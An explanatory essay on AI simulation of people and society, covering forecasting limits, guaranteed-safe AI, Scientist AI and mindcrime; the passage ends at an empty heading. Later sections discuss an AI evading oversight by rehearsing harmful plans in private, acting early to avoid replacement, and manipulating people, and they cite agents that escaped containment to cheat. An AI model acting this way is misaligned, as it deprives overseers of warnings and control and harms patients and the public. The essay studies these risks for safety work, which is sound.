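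Human participants nearly always agreed on the answer, so the scenes test whether a model understands how people typically react, not whether it can predict how two farmers with the same information will differ. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a model in which past experiences also shape how a person's state of mind develops. This might help predict such differences, but an AI would still have to find out what those experiences were.

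### The cost of simulating everybody

The brute-force alternative is to simulate every person's brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. For 8 billion people, that makes

8 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 operations per second.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 was equivalent to 20.2 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI, so the total is about 2 × 10^22 operations per second. Simulating everyone would take 400 times as much. Epoch AI also found that quarterly additions to capacity were doubling every nine months. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would reach the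 required level in about six and a half years.

Even then, the simulation would run no faster than reality. To get through ten years in one month, it would have to run 120 times as fast, which would take 48,000 times the world's computing capacity in March 2026. Carlsmith's figure is also for matching what a brain can do, not for copying a particular person's brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for such copies, which range from 10^18 operations per second, for a network of simplified nerve cells, to 10^25, for a simulation that includes the cells' chemistry. At 10^25, simulating one person would take 500 times the world's capacity. All these figures are very uncertain, and a superintelligence might find methods that need less computing power. But it would also need data about the brains of 8 billion people, which more computing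 power wouldn't provide.

Coarser models would usually be a better use of the same chips. If an AI wants to know what share of people will finish a course of antibiotics, a random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate it to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. At Carlsmith's figure, simulating 10,000 people would take 0.05% of the capacity of March 2026. A statistical model of habits by age, income and region would take far less, and would avoid the question of whether detailed copies of people are conscious. Because errors in the model don't shrink as the sample grows, the AI would often learn more by asking some real people than by simulating more artificial ones. But a sample leaves out most of the people who influence one another, and that influence can determine what a society does.

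### Why good models of people can fail to predict a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described an extreme case in 1978, which can be adapted to 100 doctors deciding whether to prescribe a new drug. The first will prescribe it whatever the others do, the second once one colleague does, the third once two do, and so on. Eventually all 100 prescribe it. But if the second doctor waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first prescribes the drug and nobody follows. A model that was exactly right about 99 doctors and slightly wrong about one would predict 100 prescribers when there was only one.

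Real groups are rarely arranged so delicately. If the doctors decided independently, small errors about individuals would mostly cancel out. But in 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed that influence can make outcomes unpredictable in practice too. More than 14,000 people visited their website, Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

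All the worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar visitors, so any differences between them came from chance and visitors' influence on each other. Popular songs became more popular in the worlds with download counts than among the independent visitors, and the top song varied from world to world. The best songs, as judged by the independent visitors, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among the independent visitors came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers strengthened the influence by listing songs in order of popularity, success became even less predictable.

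Even an AI that knew every visitor's taste might be unable to predict the winning song. But it could estimate each song's chance of winning by running many simulated worlds, much as weather forecasters run many slightly different forecasts. For the antibiotic, it might find that careless use dies out in 70 runs out of 100 and becomes normal in the other 30. Those odds would be useful but hard to check, because there is only one real outcome to compare them with. The Music Lab team could see how much chance mattered only because it had eight worlds to compare.

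Individual lives are also hard to predict, partly because they depend on employers, landlords and other people. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families by the time the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of about 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

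The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the most complex methods. The best entries from many different teams were all about equally poor, which suggests that the data lacked much of the information needed for better predictions. A survey of a nine-year-old's family can't include later events, such as a factory closing five years afterward. Better methods might still find more in the same data, and the AI systems of 2026 are much stronger than anything the teams had.

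### Testing simulated societies

Language models have made it possible to simulate large groups without writing a rule for each person. OASIS, a system from 2024, can run up to a million language-model agents on a simulated social network. Compared with real Twitter records, its simulated posts reached roughly the right number of users, but through shorter chains of reposting. The agents also followed the crowd more readily than people do, which could distort the kind of influence that Music Lab studied.

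A simulated society can match a real one overall even when its members behave differently from real people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents in a network that had to choose between helping their neighbours and helping themselves. The best model reproduced the overall level of cooperation in human groups, but its individual agents did not behave as the people did. The paper therefore recommends checking individual decisions as well as the overall result, and concludes that such simulations can't currently replace experiments on people.

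A simulation can match a population's total behavior and still mispredict the effects of a change. If half of a region's farmers always overuse antibiotics and the other half never do, a model in which every farmer overuses them half the time gives the same total. But a fine for frequent offenders would affect only the first group in reality, while in the model every farmer would offend equally often. Even a close match to a past event may be weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because the language model's training data may have described the event. Repeatedly predicting the effects of new policies before anybody knows them would be a stronger test.

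### When a policy changes the rules

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas explained why models that fit the past can fail when a government uses them to choose a policy. People form expectations about policy and act on them, so a new policy can change the patterns the model learned. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

His examples included the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment follows this rule:

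unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that for many years people expect 2% inflation, and actual inflation varies between 1% and 3%. An economist studying those years finds that unemployment falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation. By that pattern, raising inflation from 2% to 6% would cut unemployment from 6% to 4%. It does at first, but once workers and companies come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%. The economist's model fit the past perfectly, but it left out expectations because they had never changed.

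An AI could make the same mistake about antibiotics. It might learn accurately from records of ordinary sales how farmers respond to prices. But if it then announced that a ban would start in a year, farmers might buy several years' supply at once, and the AI couldn't have predicted this from those records or from more data of the same kind.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want, what they know and what they can do, and then work out how they would respond to a new policy. Simulating people with a mental world model is similar, and a superintelligence would presumably do it far better than economists can. The method depends on finding things that stay the same when the policy changes, but people's wants may change too. Judging by the money games, today's simulated people are also too rational. An AI could reduce the risk by introducing a policy in one region first, though people may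 respond differently to a trial they expect to end.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can also react to a forecast. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can often publish a correct prediction about people who will read it and respond, if the forecaster takes their response into account.

Consider a bank whose depositors worry about each other. If an AI publishes a forecast that a share p of them will withdraw their money, the share who really do so is 0.1 + 0.6p. One in ten would leave anyway, and the forecast frightens others:

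| Published forecast | Actual withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 16% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 34% |

A published forecast comes true only if p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.25. The AI can also find this number by running a simulation repeatedly, using each result as the next forecast. Each round removes 40% of the remaining error.

Grunberg and Modigliani's general argument works whenever the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The actual share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so it is at least as high as a forecast of 0% and no higher than a forecast of 100%. It must therefore equal the forecast at some point from 0% to 100%.

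If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that remains correct once published. For example, a government might guarantee all deposits only if the AI forecasts that more than 20% of depositors will leave. With the guarantee, only 5% would leave. After a forecast of 20% or less, there would be no guarantee and 30% would leave. Any single percentage the AI published would therefore be wrong. It could still truthfully announce that 30% will leave without a guarantee and 5% with one, as long as the government still gave the guarantee after that announcement.

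A jump in the other direction can make several forecasts correct. If 10% of depositors leave after any forecast below 50%, and 90% leave after any higher one, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true. An AI that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though it would save the bank.

The AI can avoid these problems by keeping its forecast private, but the forecast may become wrong once the AI acts on it. In the first example, assume that depositors who see no forecast behave as if it were 0%. Then 10% withdraw, and a private forecast of 10% is right if the AI does nothing. But the AI presumably wanted the forecast to help it decide how to act. If it withdraws its own large deposit and the other depositors notice, they may treat this as a warning. If they react as they would to a published forecast of 20%, then 22% withdraw, more than twice as many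 as the AI expected.

### Simulating oneself and one's rivals

To predict the effect of withdrawing its deposit from the bank, the AI has to include itself in the simulation. It can't include a complete copy, because the copy would be running the same simulation, with another copy inside it, and so on. It can use a summary of its behaviour instead, such as "withdraw the deposit if more than 15% of the other depositors are likely to leave". The summary must also cover its later decisions. If the AI would respond to a bank run by lending the bank money, a simulation that left this out would overstate how bad the run would be.

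Rosas (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separates three things that an AI might model: how the world responds to actions, how an agent responds to what it observes, and the course of events that the two produce together. The third can help simplify the first. In one of his examples, a model of the world's response to every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, but a model of only what can happen with the actual agent needs a finite number. An AI with settled habits might therefore predict its own future with fairly little computation. That model would be of little use for testing a plan that breaks those habits, because it covers only the situations they lead to.

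Rivals are also hard to simulate, because they respond to what they think the AI will do. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models at xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and let them try out sequences of moves in a simulator first. The simulator checked whether moves were legal, but the models had to predict the opponent's replies themselves, and their predictions were often wrong. The models also lost track of the board. When they tested single moves, 96% were legal, but only 37% of sequences of five to eight moves were legal throughout. Even so, the strongest models won more often with the simulator, so rehearsing with imperfect predictions of an opponent can be better than not rehearsing.

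A rival that can simulate the AI is harder to deal with than one that is merely skilled. Suppose two companies can each launch a drug in the north or the south. The AI's company earns 60 in the north or 40 in the south if it is alone there, and nothing if its rival launches in the same region. The rival wants to minimize those earnings. If the AI simulates the market and settles on the north, a rival that can reproduce the simulation will go north too. If the AI foresees this and switches to the south, the rival can foresee the switch. More detailed simulation doesn't help either of them, because the rival can predict any choice that the AI can work out in advance.

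The AI can protect itself by choosing at random. If it goes north with a probability of 0.4, it earns an average of 0.6 × 40 = 24 when the rival goes north and 0.4 × 60 = 24 when the rival goes south. Even a rival that knows these exact probabilities can't push the average below 24. But the AI can't predict its own launch either until it draws the random number, so it has to prepare for both regions.

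## Whether rehearsal in simulation protects the people outside it

An AI that rehearses its plans in simulation will probably make fewer mistakes by its own standards. But the people affected by those plans may have different standards, and they won't know what happened in the simulation unless somebody shows them. So even an accurate simulation may not protect them.

### Mistakes without victims

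Suppose the AI simulates 1,000 ways of distributing its antibiotic, and 300 of them would spread resistance. Those 300 mistakes use only computing time and infect nobody. If the AI learned by trial and error in real hospitals instead, patients would suffer the consequences of each mistake.

Rehearsal also gives the AI a chance to reject irreversible actions. The simulation in the first example missed 5% of bad plans. With such a simulation, an AI that would otherwise carry out 100 plans, 30 of them bad, would carry out only one or two of the bad ones.

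This benefit depends on what the AI would have done without the simulation. In that example, it would have done nothing. The simulation makes it willing to carry out about 65 plans in 100, of which about 63 succeed and one or two end in disaster. The benefits may outweigh the harm, although the people who gain may not be the ones who are harmed.

Finally, a simulation can let people inspect the AI's forecast before it acts. An AI that acts from trained habits may offer no forecast. If an AI with a simulator predicts that its plan will save many lives in rich countries but spread resistance in poor ones, people can reject the plan even if the AI rates it highly. Two research proposals build on this idea by separating the system that predicts from the system that acts.

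### Guaranteed-safe AI: a proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't establish that a powerful AI is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to support their safety claims with calculations too.

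Their design has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether a proposed output meets the specification according to the world model. For the antibiotic, the specification might require that resistance have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 10% within ten years.

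The verifier takes the AI's release plan, the model and the specification. Ideally it produces a *proof certificate* that a short, trusted program can check. If no proof is available, it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The plan goes ahead only if the verifier approves it, so people don't need to understand how the AI came up with it.

A proof covers every course of events that the model allows, while random rollouts only sample them. If 1,000 rollouts contain no violation, the chance of a violation in another rollout could still be about 3 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They place learned black-box simulators, like the ones that misled Singh's walking robots, just above having no world model at all, and rank causal models that human experts have fully audited higher.

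People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing the ways people might behave and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. For example, the list might cover farmers using anything from none of the drug to ten times the recommended dose. The plan can then be checked without predicting what farmers will do. But if the list is very broad, every release plan might fail, and if it is too narrow, it might omit what farmers actually do.

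### When the world model leaves something out

The design requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of allowing too many possibilities, but the verifier can't confirm that it does. ARIA's *Funded projects* explains that a certificate shows that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. If the model leaves out how bacteria exchange resistance genes, a drug can be unsafe even though its certificate is valid. The model also needn't include the river below a factory if the specification doesn't mention the fish in it.

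Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for allowing for errors in the model. Suppose the model goes wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and the model covers ten years in 120 monthly steps, the guaranteed probability is 89%. With 3,650 daily steps and the same ε per step, it is 2.6%. To guarantee 99% over 120 steps, ε would have to be about one in 12,000. Somebody must also know ε, and a proof inside the model can't establish it.

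They therefore recommend monitoring the AI while it operates and switching to a backup system if events differ from the model's predictions. This suits a self-driving car, which can pull over. For the antibiotic, a monitor could detect that resistance was rising faster than predicted, but no backup system could retrieve the resistant bacteria. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period and requiring a new proof before it continues, which fits the drug better. The first approval might cover a few hospitals for six months.

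### What became of Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple set out to put these ideas into practice as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan in early 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a verifying *gatekeeper*.

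The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

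Software is a good place to start because engineers can write down most of what affects a program. In an earlier American military research programme, components that had been proved correct withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that guarantees about software can hold in practice, but it doesn't show that anyone could give similar guarantees about an epidemic. Ammann hopes to extend this work to epidemiology and climate science eventually, but says the goal there may have to change from correctness to consistency. That would be a weaker guarantee, because a model of drug resistance can be consistent and still be wrong.

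Ammann also expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and that people will still have to audit these.

### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has a different proposal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories that might explain the available observations, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Neither part has a goal in the world that its answers could serve. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build a safer kind of AI.

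*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained on statements, each labelled as a direct observation or as something that somebody said. If a company reports that resistance is rare, the predictor learns only that the company made this claim. The claim may be true, or the company may have had another reason for making it. Users can then ask the predictor whether resistance would exceed 10% within ten years of a worldwide release.

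The predictor gives either a probability or no prediction. Before releasing an answer or approving an action, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much this would raise the odds of a specified harm. For example, if the probability of harm would rise from 1% to 2%, the odds would roughly double. If the limit were a 50% increase in the odds, the system would withhold the answer or block the action.

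In Bengio's design, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. Forecasts that 10% or 90% of a bank's depositors would withdraw their money could both come true once published. If developers rewarded the predictor for later accuracy, it might learn to give whichever forecast made people easier to predict. Instead, the predictor only works out what would follow from each forecast, and a separate program chooses between the forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit.

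Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because to bring about a serious and difficult harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the training target equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect R and C to be small, but no measurements from a working system.

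A critic can object that a predictor might develop hidden goals that nobody rewarded. Defenders of such predictors reply that the predictor must explain its harder predictions in ordinary language, and that a hidden goal would either show up in those explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that a predictor might hold some beliefs it can't put into words, so inspecting its explanations can't completely rule out hidden goals.

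Scientist AI may cope better with gaps in its knowledge than a system with a single world model, because it weighs several theories. Suppose theories in which bacteria can defeat the new drug have a combined weight of 20%, and under those theories resistance has a 50% chance of spreading. The predictor would then report a risk of at least 10%, even if the theory with the most weight predicted none. But if no theory included the relevant mechanism, the estimate could still be far too low.

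The safety argument's standard for the predictor is the best conclusion its data support, rather than the truth. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or dangers that the data don't reveal. More computing power would bring the predictor closer to what the data imply, but it couldn't supply missing observations.

A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has goals. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do and then carry out the answers. They propose another guardrail against this, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

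### Whose success the simulation measures

Both designs are meant to make simulation serve human standards of safety. An AI that builds a simulator for its own use isn't bound by those standards. If it cared only about the drug company's sales, as in the earlier example, it would release the antibiotic even if its simulation accurately predicted the harm to patients. A better simulator might make things worse for patients, by helping the AI find a more harmful plan that raised sales further.

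A written specification helps only if it captures what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measure that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it once a capable planner optimises for it. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, unlike a reward that it can always increase. If the specification requires that resistance be very likely to stay below 10%, an AI that has met it has no reason to lower the reported figure further by discouraging hospitals from testing. But the AI could still meet the limit in a way that people would have objected to if they had thought of it.

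People who review the forecasts may miss the same harms. If a simulation leaves out the river below the factory, the effect on fish will be missing from its report rather than listed as unknown. Someone who depends on the river might notice this at once, so a review by people with varied knowledge can reveal gaps that a more careful calculation would not.

### The warnings that rehearsal removes

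Small failures in the real world often warn people before a large one. Suppose an AI with harmful goals needs ten small real-world trials to perfect a plan, and each has a 20% chance of alerting somebody. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the AI practises only in a private simulation, people may not learn of its intentions until it carries out the plan.

Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. These incidents led to published investigations. If the agents had failed only in private simulations, investigators would have had much less to study.

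An AI that uses simulation to correct every mistake it can foresee will look reliable, and people may give it more freedom as a result. The remaining mistakes will mostly be those its model can't represent, so people might learn little from a long accident-free record about how bad the first accident will be.

A defender of rehearsal can reply that simulated failures are warnings too, and that they don't hurt anyone. If overseers could read a complete record of the 1,000 simulated release plans, they might learn more about the AI than they would from a few real accidents. The plans it chose to pursue would also show what it was trying to achieve. This is a good reply if overseers get the record and take it seriously.

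People might not take a simulated failure seriously. In an open letter published by Transformer, Bengio (2026) recalls that he played down his colleagues' arguments about the dangers of AI for a long time, until ChatGPT came out. This is only one person's account, and ChatGPT was a demonstration of ability rather than an accident, but it suggests that a real event can persuade someone whom predictions did not. People also ignore real accidents. The argument that rehearsal in simulation deprives people of warnings is therefore strongest when the rehearsal is secret, and much weaker if people can see the failures and have the power to act on them.

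### Predicting people in order to persuade them

An AI testing its antibiotic plan has to predict how patients will react to advice. It could use those predictions to explain clearly why they should finish a course of tablets, or to persuade them to demand a drug they don't need. A simulation that helps with one will often help with the other. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that people could misuse even Scientist AI to model voters and produce tailored propaganda.

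AI systems can already persuade people without simulating each listener in detail, because they can respond to what the person says. Experiments have shown that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions.

Persuasion can also be hidden. For example, a chatbot could recommend the new antibiotic whenever a user mentions an infection, without saying that the drug company wants it to. If millions of people used the chatbot, even a small effect on each person's habits could add a lot to careless use of the drug.

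It isn't clear how much more persuasive an AI would become if it could simulate people better. Today's digital twins predict individuals poorly, so simulating each listener might add little for now. Simulated groups are better at ranking messages by their effect, which is probably more useful to a campaign. An AI could use them to compare thousands of messages without showing real people the ones that fail, whether it aimed to inform patients or to manipulate them.

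### Would a single chance make an AI cautious?

The limits of simulation may reassure some readers. Suppose an AI wants something that people would stop it from getting if they found out. It might have only one chance, because people would shut it down after a failed attempt. Its model of the world is imperfect, and a search for the best plan tends to favour plans that look better in the model than they would turn out in reality, so a rational AI should hold back.

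This conclusion depends on what the AI believes about its model. In the first example, the test was worth 48 when the simulation missed 5% of bad plans. If it actually misses 50%, acting on a plan that passes has an expected value of 63 − 150 = −87. An AI that believes the figure is 5% will still act, because it expects to gain 48. Singh's simulators likewise predicted success for walking policies that then fell. A superintelligence would presumably be better at judging its own errors, but it couldn't test that judgement on an unprecedented plan without attempting the plan.

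The AI must also be able to wait without losing too much. In the example, acting without a test was worth −230, which is worse than doing nothing if doing nothing is worth 0. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, or a rival to get ahead of it, might value doing nothing at −300. It would then act at once, even if it knew that it would probably fail. A plan that fails to achieve the AI's goal can still do people great harm.

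Dalrymple and colleagues defend their proposal by pointing out that many of the most worrying scenarios assume an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, and people could use them to check AI systems. This is a useful challenge to anyone who says the world is too complex to model safely but not too complex for an AI to take over.

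An AI only needs to predict what affects whether its plan succeeds, while a safety proof has to cover every harm that the specification forbids. An accurate model inside the AI would also be of little use to overseers who couldn't read or trust it. And a reckless AI can be dangerous without an accurate model.

The argument holds for an AI that knows its model is unreliable, has time and would lose a great deal by failing. Such an AI would probably delay, collect more data or try something smaller, and people might notice. But this protection would weaken as its model improved.

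### Goals, access and independent checks

The arguments on both sides can be right because they make different assumptions about who sets the AI's goals and who oversees it. For example, two AIs could have the same simulator of antibiotic use. One belongs to a drug company, which tells it to maximise sales and keeps the results private. It could use the simulator to find the most profitable plan, despite the harm that plan would cause. The other must keep antibiotic resistance within limits that patients, doctors and farmers helped to set, and a regulator can see its predictions and stop the drug's release. This AI could use the simulator to rule out the harmful plan.

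Dalrymple and colleagues say that the public should ideally decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable. That deliberation would settle whose goals count, but the regulator also needs to see more than the AI's preferred forecast. An AI that ran 1,000 simulations and presented only the most attractive one would mislead the regulator even if every number in it were correct. The regulator should be able to see the plans that failed and ask its own questions, such as what happens if farmers ignore the rules.

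Somebody must also check the model against evidence that its builders didn't choose. A second copy of the predictor would catch some mistakes, but it would probably miss the same hazards if it learned from the same data. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls. Researchers may eventually be able to infer a superintelligence's own model from its choices, but Richens and colleagues tested their method only in a world of 20 states. For the antibiotic, a more practical check would be a small release in hospitals that the company didn't select. An outside laboratory would measure resistance and have the authority to stop the trial if the forecast proved wrong.

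## The moral standing and influence of simulated people

Mistakes made in a simulation harm no one, provided that the simulated patients feel nothing. If they could suffer, the AI would harm them by testing bad release plans. Simulated reasoners might also affect the outside world by influencing the predictions that the simulator relies on.

### From an accurate model to a person

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *mindcrime* for moral harm that happens inside a computation. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might do this without being cruel, only to improve its predictions.

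Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) had already explained how this could happen by accident. Astronomers who deduced Neptune's existence from the odd movements of Uranus had to calculate the position of a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. An AI trying to predict people precisely may likewise need a model that works through their thoughts step by step. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an introduction to the problem, makes the same point about aircraft. A rough model needs little more than the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer's model has to simulate the air flowing over the wings.

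Suppose the AI wants to know what a particular farmer will do when half his herd falls ill. A rough model might contain one number for how readily he buys antibiotics. A better one might represent his fear of losing the farm, his memory of the last outbreak and his doubts about the cost. If someone asked a precise enough model whether it was conscious, it would say yes, for much the same reasons the farmer would. Yudkowsky and Arbital conclude that such a model may be a person, though not necessarily the same person as the farmer. The AI would compare many versions of the model with the farmer's behaviour and discard those that predicted badly, which would kill them if the models are people.

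### How much life the rollouts could contain

Suppose the AI runs a million rollouts, each covering one day in the lives of 10,000 modelled people:

10^6 × 10^4 × 1 day = 10^10 person-days ≈ 27 million person-years

Ten billion simulated days is about 340,000 lifetimes of 80 years. Simulating them would take all the world's AI chips of March 2026 about 16 months, using Carlsmith's figure for the computing power of a brain, but a superintelligence might have far more chips. The number of real people doesn't limit the total, because the AI can run many versions of each person. It would also have reason to simulate bad outcomes in order to avoid them. If one simulated day in a hundred included serious illness, that would be 100 million days of illness.

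Arbital counts it as murder to stop and erase a conscious program. On that view, each rollout would end in 10,000 deaths. Matolcsi takes a milder view of deletion in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He imagines that he is one of many temporary copies of himself, and says that being deleted would be no worse than forgetting a drunken party, because another copy lives on. This is less comforting for a copy that has become a different person after years in a simulation, and it doesn't excuse any suffering before the deletion.

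### Can a computation be conscious?

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries tend to cause and that makes a creature cry out and protect the injured part. On this view, a computer that reproduced the role in enough detail would feel pain. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person still behaves normally and reports the same experiences. If chips can't support consciousness, the person's consciousness must either vanish at a single replacement or fade while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed, and Chalmers finds both implausible.

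Opponents reply that a simulated mind has no experiences, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. In the first long comment on *Dreams of AIXI*, a reader claimed that "simulation does not create things" and that experience requires the right sort of physical process, whatever the program. The commenter offered this as a postulate and admitted that few people on the forum shared it. A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is then about whether simulating a mind produces a real mind, as simulating a calculator produces real addition.

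Recent work hasn't settled whether simulated people would be conscious. In 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would make it unlikely in ordinary computers. That year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including Bengio and Chalmers, proposed looking in AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a central workspace that makes information available to the whole system. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts. A simulated person without these features might still have feelings, because the theories may be wrong. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics: What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind?*, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses the term "mind crime" for the abuse,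 exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general, which would include a conscious AI as well as the people it simulates.

Even a 1% chance that such detailed models are conscious could matter a great deal, because at that probability the million rollouts contain an expected 270,000 person-years of experience.

### Would useful predictions need that much detail?

For most questions about society, a random sample or a statistical model would be enough. The AI would have the most reason to simulate a person in detail when it must predict how that person will respond to something new, such as how a health minister would answer an argument she hasn't heard before.

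Yudkowsky doubts that leaving out detail would make a model of a person safe. An AI might represent a range of possible ministers instead of one exact minister, and reduce some parts of her mind to summaries. What remained might still be conscious, since the human mind may not be the simplest kind that can be conscious. So a rough model isn't automatically harmless, but this gives little reason to worry about a few equations for infection and prescribing rates.

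He also rejects the reply that an AI clever enough to create such models would be clever enough not to. A less advanced AI might create one by accident while trying to understand its own programmers. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee that an AI would care about the people it simulates. An AI that cared only about drug sales would avoid simulating people in detail only when the detail wasted computing power, and that reason would weaken as computing power became cheaper. An AI that did care would still have to know which computations to avoid.

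### Certifying that a model is not a person

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns either "not a person" or "don't know" for a given computation. It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless computations, but must never return "not a person" for a person. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless. A useful one would immediately clear the equations for drug resistance, as well as some models of farmers that are good enough to plan with. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, because the test doesn't have to classify every computation.

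Yudkowsky said he had no such test, apart from trivial ones. Arbital explains why one may be very hard to find. Philosophers disagree about which computations are conscious. Even a category that sounds harmless, such as models of gravity, may be unsafe to approve as a whole, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person. And if the test blocks the AI's best way of modelling people, the AI will look for the next best, much as policies exploit a flawed simulator. The next best might be a person in a form that the test's designers never imagined.

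One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why people couldn't leave this problem to the AI. He replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another reader suggested that the AI could reason about the abstract properties of a forbidden model without running it, much as Hollerith reasoned about his list program, and Yudkowsky accepted the distinction. Long before it could simulate anyone in detail, an AI might also learn which computations would worry people. It could then avoid running the doubtful ones, although people's worries might not match which computations are actually conscious.

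Arbital's alternative is an AI that doesn't model minds in detail. Such an AI could design the antibiotic, because the chemistry doesn't involve anybody's thoughts, but epidemiologists would have to predict how people would use it. The restriction would also make the AI worse at manipulating its overseers. But the restriction would be hard to enforce strictly, because even following written instructions involves working out what their author meant.

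Some precautions don't require knowing whether simulated people have moral standing. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, in case the models' welfare matters. An AI could similarly save its simulated people instead of deleting them, and leave out pain that is irrelevant to its decision. But it may not be able to leave out suffering when it is testing whether a drug causes it.

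### Reasoners inside a predictor

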